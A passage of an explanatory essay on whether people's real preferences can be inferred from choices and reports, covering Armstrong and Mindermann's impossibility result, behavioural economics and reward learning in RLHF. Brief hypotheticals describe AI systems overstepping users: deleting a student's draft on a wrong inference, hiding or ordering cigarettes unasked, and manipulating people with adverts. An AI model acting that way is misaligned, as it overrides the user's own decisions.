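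Alexander also doubts there is a sharp line between preferences and constraints. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, he imagines that a demon controls his leg nerves with a dimmer switch. At 25% he can shuffle along in agony if his life depends on it, and at 24% he can't. It would be strange to call his immobility a mere preference at 25% and a disability at 24%. Similarly, you can always hold your breath for one more second, but you can't hold it for three minutes.

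Finally, he complains that Caplan's theory has become unfalsifiable. Some people with severe psychosis keep attacking armed police who are threatening to shoot them. If Caplan says that they preferred to die, no result of his test could count against him. Fitting a utility function to any behaviour whatsoever has the same problem. Caplan could avoid it by accepting that such people are not acting on an unusual preference, but then he needs a way to identify similar cases.

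In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan says that strange preferences usually explain strange behaviour better than mental illness does, though he does not consider mental illness a false category. He may be right about some diagnoses. But his claim that people with these diagnoses fit the rational model at least as well as everyone else is modest, because everyone else often violates it.

### Which violations could hidden motives explain?

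Motives that stay the same from one choice to the next can account for some departures from the axioms much better than others:

| Departure | Could a hidden motive explain it? |
|---|---|
| Avoiding free information | Yes, if guilt depends on what the person knows |
| Paying to remove an option | Yes, if she expects it to tempt her |
| Choosing in a circle, as Maurice does | Yes, if turning an option down changes how she feels about the others |
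| The Allais and common-ratio choices | Yes, if she minds giving up a sure gain enough |
| The reverse Allais choices | Not by regret over a lost certainty |
| Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher | Probably not, where practice removes the pattern |
| Choosing differently when the wording changes | Only if the wording itself counts as part of the outcome |
| Answering the same question differently each time | Not by a motive that stays the same |

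Adding regret as a motive makes the reverse Allais choices harder to explain. People who make these choices take the risk when a sure fortune is on offer and play safer when it isn't. Blavatskyy and colleagues found this reverse pattern in about a fifth of experimental designs. An analyst could suggest that those participants enjoyed the thrill of giving up a certainty, but would then have to assume opposite motives for different prizes and odds.

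People mostly stopped showing preference reversals after a few rounds of losing money. They might have had a hidden motive that was too weak to be worth the losses, but a mistake is the simpler explanation.

Budget-line experiments leave even less room for hidden motives. A secret feeling that account x was lucky could explain why someone kept choosing dominated lotteries, because her taste for x would be the same in every round. But most participants in the experiment by Dembo and colleagues made choices that no utility function could fit perfectly, assuming they preferred more points to fewer, so no fixed taste for points in the three accounts, hidden or admitted, can explain all their choices.

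## Can a person's real preferences be recovered from behaviour and reports?

Caplan and Alexander could agree about everything an alcoholic does and still disagree about what he wants. Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function (a rule that scores actions in different situations) that would explain a person's behaviour. Most versions assume that people always choose the best action or depart from it only at random. But many human errors are systematic, so the machine has to infer both what a person wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it.

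### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour alone can settle both questions. They represent a person by two parts. Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. Her planner p is the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete list of what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

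p(R) = π.

The machine has to infer R from π. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that it is given the whole policy and a full description of how the environment works. It can then predict everything the person will do, so watching her for longer would add no information.

Hannah, for example, buys nicotine patches in the morning and smokes in the evening. Perhaps she wants to quit smoking, but her planner fails when she has a craving. Or perhaps her planner works perfectly, she enjoys cigarettes more than she minds the risk, and she wears the patches because she can't smoke at the office.

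Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function R fits any policy π, given a suitable planner p. If the planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, then p(R) = π for every R. Hannah's behaviour therefore fits even a reward function that values only collecting stamps.

Researchers already knew of two less serious ambiguities. Rescaling a reward function, like rescaling a VNM utility function, doesn't change anyone's choices. Different reward functions can also make the same actions optimal in one environment, but we can tell them apart by watching a rational person in enough other environments. If we don't know how rational the person is, watching them in more environments may not help.

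Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For Hannah they look like this:

| Planner | Buy patches | Don't buy | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed script | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but the first implies that she wants nothing, the second that she wants to do exactly what she does, and the third that she always does what she least wants to do.

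The same reversal works for every pair of planner and reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of each reward and then acts as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R fit Hannah's behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. Her behaviour is therefore equally consistent with a weak-willed woman who wants to be healthy and a woman who wants to be ill but plans as if she wanted the opposite.

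A machine acting on Hannah's behalf would behave very differently depending on which pair it assumed. It would help her quit if it took her to be weak-willed, but order her cigarettes if it took her to be a contented smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, while this uncertainty remains, whatever the machine does will fall short under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose it can only supply cigarettes or withhold them. If it tosses a coin, it will be wrong half the time whatever Hannah wants, and if it favours either option, it risks being wrong more often.

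### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, seems to count against the theory that Hannah gets everything backwards. To test whether it does, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose that the shortest program for Hannah's policy is a million symbols long, and that simple operations such as "apply this planner to this reward function" take 50 symbols each. Adding 50 symbols to a program for any planner and reward function that together produce her policy gives a program for the policy itself. So no such pair can be shorter than 999,950 symbols. But we can build a degenerate pair from the policy with two short additions, "give a reward of 1 to the action the policy selects" and "take the action with the highest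 reward". This pair needs about 1,000,100 symbols, which is within about 150 symbols of the minimum. Reversing a pair adds similarly little length, since it only takes two minus signs.

These results have been proved for "reasonable" programming languages, in which such operations are short. Some restriction like this is necessary, because one could invent a language with a one-symbol name for the correct pair and very long names for all the others. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the operations are short in any ordinary one.

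So far, the argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the correct pair, by which they mean one that matches human judgements about rationality, is a good deal more complex. This is their Conjecture 9, and they argue for it without proving it. They give three reasons:

- The correct pair has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair contains no such details.
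- People disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, so a particular answer must contain information that is not in the policy.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time and have not found one.

The reasons are weaker than they look. They would have to show that the correct pair is more complex than the shortest program for Hannah's policy, which is itself very complex. If her brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a set of goals, the shortest program might describe those parts, and then the correct pair would add almost no complexity. The disagreement between people is more relevant, but it may not add much complexity either, since picking one answer from a thousand takes only ten binary digits.

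Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity is a poor guide. The correct pair would then be simpler than the degenerate pairs and its own mirror image, but by so little that a different choice of programming language could reverse the ranking.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if we also count how long the programs take to run. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as a Hannah who follows a script in the mornings and takes the highest reward in the evenings.

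### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is that people rarely do the opposite of what they want. This would rule out the Hannah who gets everything backwards, but it wouldn't help us choose between the weak-willed Hannah and the contented smoker.

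Looking at how a person's brain reaches a decision might help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging her chances from his confidence. The two reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read the algorithm in her head and saw that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above 50%, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to work out which part of her brain represented her chance of winning, because neurons aren't labelled with what they represent.

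We could also assume that people make good use of limited time and thinking power, so that many biases are sensible shortcuts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour this approach because a list of known biases will be wrong if psychologists have missed an important one. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They discuss the idea that our biases were the best use of limited thinking power in our ancestors' environments, but consider it extremely hard to apply and object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

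### Would it help to ask her?

Hannah says that she wants to quit smoking, but saying so is itself behaviour, so it was already part of her policy. Her statement fits the weak-willed explanation, but a contented smoker who wanted to avoid a lecture would say the same, and so would a Hannah who was following a script.

The machine can't learn anything from her words without an assumption about when people report their motives truthfully. It could assume, for instance, that people usually tell the truth about their goals in private, when they have nothing to gain by lying. Her statement would then be evidence that she is not a contented smoker.

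This assumption protects the machine against some misreports but not others. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants overrated themselves even in private, and people may deceive themselves about their motives in the same way. A sincere report can also be wrong because the person never noticed what influenced her. A machine that took the stocking shoppers' reports at face value would infer that one of four identical pairs was better than the others. But a machine that ignored reports would lose a lot of useful information, since the people Morris and colleagues studied were quite accurate about how much they cared about each feature of a home.

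Psychologists could tell the machine when reports are accurate only if they had another source of information about what people want. Morris and colleagues used choices, and assumed that people tended to choose the homes they valued more. If everyone had chosen the homes they valued less, the fitted weights would have the wrong sign, and the most accurate reports would look like the least accurate. Nobody thinks this happened, but the study supports trusting reports only if we already assume that choices roughly follow preferences, and that assumption is in dispute when Hannah's words and choices conflict.

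Armstrong and Mindermann have a different reason for not relying solely on a person's assessment of her own rationality: it changes too easily. What people say about their values can depend on the order of the questions. Some of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their minds about the Allais choices after reading a short argument. People also tend to overlook their own biases. The machine would therefore have to decide whether to believe what Hannah says after seeing her doctor or after a bad day at work.

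This is a good reason not to treat any one answer as final, but the machine could ask her many times, in different ways, and give more weight to answers that stay the same. This assumes that stable answers are more likely to be true, which is plausible, but an excuse she has repeated for years would also be stable.

### A bias that choices cannot reveal

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the machine has an exact model of how the environment works. A real machine may observe a person's choices but not their outcomes. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that it can then be impossible to tell whether the person is biased.

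In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that each succeed with a fixed probability, and she learns from the results. Imagine a driver who uses one of two navigation apps each morning. The first finds the fastest route on 80% of days and the second on 40%, but she sometimes misjudges how well an app has done. She recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an app's true success rate is μ, the rate that she experiences is

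ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, the apps seem to her to succeed at these rates:

- First app: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82
- Second app: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66

Another driver judges every result correctly but lives in a city where the apps really do succeed 82% and 66% of the time. Both drivers start with the same beliefs. Each morning, they each randomly draw a success rate that they find plausible for each app and use the app with the higher number, a rule called Thompson sampling. If the two have had the same experiences so far, they have the same chance of seeing a success today. Their beliefs therefore develop in the same way, and any sequence of choices is equally likely from either driver. An algorithm given only their choices of app cannot identify the driver more accurately than by guessing, however much data it has.

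The biased driver in this example still learns which app is better. But if u were 0.3 and v were 0.8, the apps would seem to succeed 40% and 60% of the time. She would then prefer the worse app and look just like an unbiased driver for whom that app was better.

Biechy and colleagues also simulated such users. Statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices identified the biased users about 50% of the time, no better than chance. An observer who could see the results as well as the choices learned to tell the users apart. This suggests that designers should collect data on how people's choices turn out, not just more records of the choices.

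Confirmation bias is easier to detect. In the model, the more a user with this bias already trusts an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failure for a success. She may stay with a bad option permanently because she reinterprets each new failure. In one simulation, the biased users' shortfall after 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of the unbiased users.

The observer can expose this bias by making an app fail on purpose. An unbiased driver will stop trusting it and switch, while a biased driver who already trusts it will keep using it. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough failures in a row will separate the two as reliably as the observer likes, if the biased driver trusts the app enough at the start. In their simulations, separating them well took 16 rounds when the observer could also make the user keep choosing the same option, and 27 when the user was free to switch.

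The same test can fail for a fixed bias like the first driver's. If she never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she and her unbiased counterpart will react to deliberate failures in the same way, and Biechy and colleagues prove that the two can't be distinguished by any series of such failures. With v = 0.5, she would mistake about half of the deliberate failures for successes, while her counterpart would recognise them all. Their choices should then diverge, but nobody has worked out how quickly.

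These results come from simulated users. A real driver would probably delete the app long before the sixteenth failure. Biechy and colleagues accept that such a test would be far too disruptive and think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Interventions can also change what people do instead of revealing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

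### Using bets to identify mistakes

Economists have also looked for ways to tell mistakes from unusual preferences. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, start with mistaken beliefs, because an observer can infer what people believe from their bets and check it against the facts.

Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she has a 45% chance of winning $1. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she has a 55% chance. Let q be the probability that she gives to tails. Tails is the better bet for her only if

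0.45q > 0.55(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 0.55. If she bets on tails, then, she holds a false belief about the coin. This conclusion assumes that she prefers a higher chance of winning a dollar and doesn't care how the coin lands. Someone who wanted to avoid calling it a mistake would have to say that she likes to bet on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails, which Köszegi and Rabin call a "wacky" set of preferences.

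The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Once we know she makes this mistake, we can learn more about her preferences. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round, and that after six tails she prefers the opposite. Both times she attaches the blueberries to the side she thinks is due, so she must like them more. Without the gambler's fallacy, we couldn't tell which berries she prefers.

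The assumptions about money and coins are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Köszegi and Rabin admit that choices can't confirm them, but point out that ordinary revealed preference also depends on untestable assumptions. A woman might always choose cake over a painful death and yet be happiest if someone imposed the painful death on her. We can't rule this out from her choices, because they only show what she prefers when she has a choice. We reject it only because we assume that having a choice doesn't change which outcome is better for her.

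Very weak assumptions are sometimes enough to infer a person's preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't mean that we can never infer them. Favouring simple explanations also becomes more useful once those assumptions are in place, because one false belief about coins explains many bets.

Bets can also reveal what people expect of themselves. A teenager might take up smoking because she wrongly believes that she will soon quit. Suppose that Hannah can choose to receive a small payment next year either if she is still smoking or if she has stopped. She bets on having stopped but is still smoking a year later, so it seems that she was wrong about herself. But perhaps she expected to fail and made the bet to give herself a reason to quit. Köszegi and Rabin can rule this out if the payment is too small to affect what she does. If chance events also affect whether she smokes,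 they cannot recover her beliefs from the bet.

Even a clear mistake may not show what is good for the person. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain in advance, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may still want a natural birth but be unable to go through with it, in which case her earlier choice is better. Similarly, when Hannah is calm, she may underestimate how miserable she would be without cigarettes, or she may judge this correctly but lack the self-control to stop.

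Köszegi and Rabin recommend looking for situations where such theories make different predictions. For example, we could ask Hannah, both when she is calm and when she has a craving, whether she wants someone to remove all the cigarettes from her house next month. If she tends to assume that she will always feel as she does now, her answer should depend on whether she has a craving. If her only problem is self-control, her answer should be the same both times. With a test like this, we don't have to trust what she says about her motives, as long as her answer has real consequences.

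### Is there an inner rational agent?

The method works for the coin because the woman has consistent preferences once we correct her false belief. Many behavioural economists assume the same is true of people in general. They try to work out what people would prefer without their biases and use these "purified" preferences to measure welfare. Robert Sugden calls this approach the New Consensus. As Thoma (2020) describes it, economists can attribute a single integrated set of *latent* preferences to people even if they don't behave as if they had one.

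Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that preference purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the shell distorts what the agent wants to do, and the economist has to work out the undistorted preferences. They doubt that psychology gives any reason to believe such an agent exists.

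In the disease problem, the students' choices depended on whether they read about lives saved or deaths, so purifying their preferences would mean removing the effect of the wording. But every description of the programmes has some wording, and a student may have no preference between them except those the descriptions produce. A false belief about a coin is different because it can be replaced with the correct probability.

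In his reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman finds three criticisms in this critique: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy purified preferences. He questions all three. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues clarify the view they were criticising and acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse it.

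Part of the difficulty is that economists have not agreed on what purified preferences are, as *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) points out. A defender could say that they are a standard an adviser constructs from a person's actual preferences, for instance by correcting her factual errors, so there need not be an agent inside her who holds them. But two advisers might correct Hannah's preferences differently, and there might be no fact about her mind that showed which of them was right. Armstrong and Mindermann's "reasonable" pair raises the same worry, since it only has to match human judgements about rationality, and those judgements vary.

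Claims about a person's latent preferences are most credible when correcting for a single error makes many different choices consistent, as correcting for the gambler's fallacy does. The same standard applies to regret as an explanation of choices in the Allais problem.

### Following norms instead of preferences

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, usually treat preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 alignment papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences. According to a research brief by IEAI (2026), most AI systems in large-scale use rest on the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values.

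Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace this goal. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that these preferences change over time and between situations, and that some options cannot be compared. A reward function may still be adequate for a narrow task, if people are willing to measure everything that matters on one scale. For anything broader, they propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

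They also think that present training methods have more to do with norms than most researchers realise. Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the argument that these judgements are about whether an answer meets certain standards, not what the judge wants. Someone who enjoys rude jokes can still mark one down as a reply to a customer's complaint.

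A norm-following assistant could do a lot for Hannah without knowing whether she is a weak-willed smoker or a contented one. It could tell her the truth about the risks and help her make a plan when she asks. It would not hide her cigarettes or order more without asking. A good pharmacist treats customers in much the same way. These rules limit the harm the assistant can do if it is wrong about her motives, which is an advantage over a system that tries to maximise its best guess at her reward function.

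However, a good assistant still has to know what the user wants help with. Suppose Hannah asks it on Monday to block a tobacco shop's website and on Friday to unblock it. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle whether the assistant should unblock the site. A more specific norm might settle this, such as waiting a day before undoing a request of this kind, but whoever wrote that norm would have to decide how much weight to give Monday's request against Friday's.

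Learning norms from behaviour can be as hard as learning preferences. If most drivers do 35 miles an hour where the sign says 30, they may be breaking a norm of 30 or following a norm of 35. This is the planner and reward problem applied to norms, since behaviour alone doesn't show what people are trying to do or how well they are doing it. People can write norms down and argue about them in public, which makes norms easier to check than private motives, but in this example it is unclear whether the written limit is the real norm.

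Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they want people to agree on norms for AI systems rather than have the systems infer those norms from behaviour. An agreement creates a standard where there may have been none, so there need not be a hidden fact to discover. Agreement will be harder to reach where people's interests conflict, and negotiators may misreport their motives too. For example, a tobacco company could argue that the assistant should be allowed to unblock the website in the name of Hannah's freedom to choose.

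## What happens when an AI system learns from people it assumes to be rational?

Developers who want an AI system to learn from people need a rule for inferring a reward function from behaviour, even though economists and philosophers still disagree about what people really prefer. Most use Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often and make mistakes only at random. Like a VNM-rational agent, a Boltzmann-rational person has a fixed utility for every option, but she doesn't always pick the option she values most.

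### From choices to rewards

A system can learn from demonstrations, by watching people do a task, or from comparisons, by recording which of two options they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models, relies on comparisons. Paid annotators read pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

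If r is the reward function, the chance that a Boltzmann-rational person prefers x to y is

logistic(β[r(x) − r(y)]), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If the reward for x is higher by 1, she picks x 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. For demonstrations, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. With only two actions, this gives the same formula.

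Random errors do little harm under this model. If β is 1 and annotators pick a clear answer over a muddled one 73% of the time, the formula gives the clear answer a reward about 1 higher. The other 27% of choices shrink the estimated difference but don't reverse it. Such a system would also correctly infer which options Dora preferred, even though her random errors looked like the common-ratio effect, because she still picked those options more often than not.

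Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. Someone with a β of 1 and a reward difference of 2 chooses like someone with a β of 2 and a reward difference of 1. Developers therefore usually set β to the same number, such as 1, for every annotator and question.

### Why more data does not correct a bias

In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

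Suppose three in four annotators prefer an answer that makes this mistake to one that avoids it. If d is the reward of the biased answer minus the reward of the correct one, the system has to solve

logistic(βd) = 0.75, so d = ln(0.75/0.25)/β = (ln 3)/β.

With β at 1, the biased answer gets a reward about 1.1 higher. The 95% confidence interval for d would run from about 0.65 to 1.55 after 100 comparisons, and from 1.05 to 1.14 after 10,000. The extra data makes the system more confident that the wrong answer is better.

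Treating everyone as less reliable doesn't help either. If the developers lower β to 0.5 for all the choices, d doubles to 2.2. No positive value of β can change the sign of d, because under the model, the option most people choose is always the one they value more.

### When temptation looks like preference

Researchers noticed this problem before RLHF became widespread. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studied simulated people who discount the future hyperbolically. They value a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures their impatience.

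For example, suppose k is 1 and a woman is choosing between a donut worth 10, four steps away, and a meal at a vegetarian café worth 15, six steps away. The donut is now worth 10/5 = 2 to her and the meal 15/7 = 2.14, so she sets off for the café. If her route passes the donut shop, when she is one step from its door the donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the meal, still three steps away, is worth 15/4 = 3.75, so she goes in. Someone who could foresee this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

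Evans and colleagues wrote an algorithm that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and impatience together from the path she takes. In one test, the algorithm was given three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at a café by a roundabout route. It assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

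The researchers had no independent fact about her preferences to check this against, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three trips. Of these, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges would in any case show only that the algorithm interprets behaviour as people do. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this test and list finding alternatives as a priority.

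A single trip is even more ambiguous. When the judges weren't told what the woman knew, they favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation as explanations. She might have walked past a nearer donut shop because she didn't know it was open, or because she liked the other one more.

### Can a system learn the bias as well?

The algorithm could account for hyperbolic discounting only because its designers had included it. Assuming the wrong bias can lead to strange conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But a system that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete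 her draft so that she could write it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated an optimal demonstrator, five with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. These demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. A neural network represented the planner. To score each method, the researchers worked out how much reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly but used the rewards that the method had inferred:

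| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with the rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Both successful methods relied on a normative assumption. One assumed that people are close to optimal, and the other assumed that someone already knows what people want in seven eighths of the cases.

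The neural network was also an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, a system with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planner with known rewards earned 86.9%. The exact planner wrongly assumed that biased demonstrators were optimal, but it still earned at least 87.5% when they were not noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works in these grids because a biased demonstrator may still end up at the best square. When the demonstrator's only fault was random noise, however, the same assumption failed badly, and the exact planner earned just 8.7%.

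### When a bias reveals more than rationality

A bias can even make someone's goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic and cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, whatever their goals. When drivers planned only three or five steps ahead, their behaviour varied with their goals, because those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by going off the road.

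There were four possible reward functions, so a system that had seen nothing would give each a probability of 25%. After watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, and knowing how far ahead she planned, the system typically gave her true reward function a probability of about 50%. For a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the figure was still 25%. (These are geometric means, converted from the scores that Chan and colleagues report.)

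Random errors can reveal how strong a person's preference is, much as a traveller's choices between gambles reveal how much he likes Bangkok. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, so her choices between them don't show how much better it is. If β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better option 62% of the time when the difference in reward is 0.5 and 88% of the time when the difference is 2.

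Chan and colleagues also simulated other biases in small random environments. Every type except one based on prospect theory had at least one strength at which it made inference easier than rational behaviour did, as long as the system had the correct model of the bias. But many strengths made inference harder, so biased people are not better teachers in general.

The loss from using a wrong model was much larger than these gains. When the system assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further away, and the system infers that she likes the two about equally. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This is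 encouraging because nobody will ever measure a real person's biases exactly. However, all of these people were simulated, and the researchers knew what each one wanted.

### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny errors in the model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, ruin the inferred reward. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, for any model and any set of recorded actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the system gets badly wrong.

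The proof constructs a person with a very odd quirk, such as a pilot who is unusually likely to use a thrust of exactly 0.5137, but only if she wants to land at the far left of the screen. That thrust in the data is strong evidence that she is heading left, but a system with an ordinary model of pilots would miss it. The proof depends on choosing the quirk after looking at the data, so Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

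They also prove a more reassuring result. Suppose that a person's recorded choices become steadily less likely as we move away from the reward that best explains them, and that the same is true under the system's model. Then the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2/c) × (the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions),

where c measures how fast the likelihood falls, and the gap is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Halving the gap halves the maximum error. The condition on the choices is not always met, and the paper's appendix gives a simple navigation problem that violates it.

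To test this with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate the ten players and another to play almost optimally. They mixed the two in different proportions to get models of the player that ranged from poor to perfect. The better the model, the more accurately the system inferred where the player wanted to land.

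The landing pad's position was the only unknown in this experiment, and the researchers knew the right answer. Their proofs also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, so they don't address the problem of Hannah's cigarettes. The bound is most useful when the model is already nearly right. In the Linda example, a Boltzmann model with the true rewards predicts that most people will choose the correct answer, but three quarters choose the other one. Because this gap is large, the theorem permits a large error.

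### Do annotators make systematic errors?

Random disagreement among annotators is easy to find, but errors that lean in one direction are harder to identify because we need to know which answers are wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

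A Boltzmann model can account for this kind of inconsistency. If people have no view about greetings and answer at random, their ratings cancel out and the fitted difference in reward is close to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from.

They are more worried about ratings that depend on wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, one annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100, and a more technical request for much the same thing 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, about 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. If technical language makes many annotators overlook a danger, a reward model will learn to treat dangerous requests as harmless when they sound technical.

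Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of annotators were more permissive, giving harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the stricter verdicts are correct. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will look consistent because her scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

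Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation that they weren't paying attention. They also report that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of it. Employers therefore can't easily solve the problem by screening people in advance.

Annotators' working conditions might also shift their answers in a consistent direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for this, but presents it as a plausible hypothesis to test, not an established effect.

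### Giving biased choices less weight

If a developer could tell which choices were biased, the system could learn less from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each comparison its own β. They ask a language model, the judge, how likely it is that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. If D is this probability, they set

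β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with a D of 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 gets a β of 0.05 and has almost no influence.

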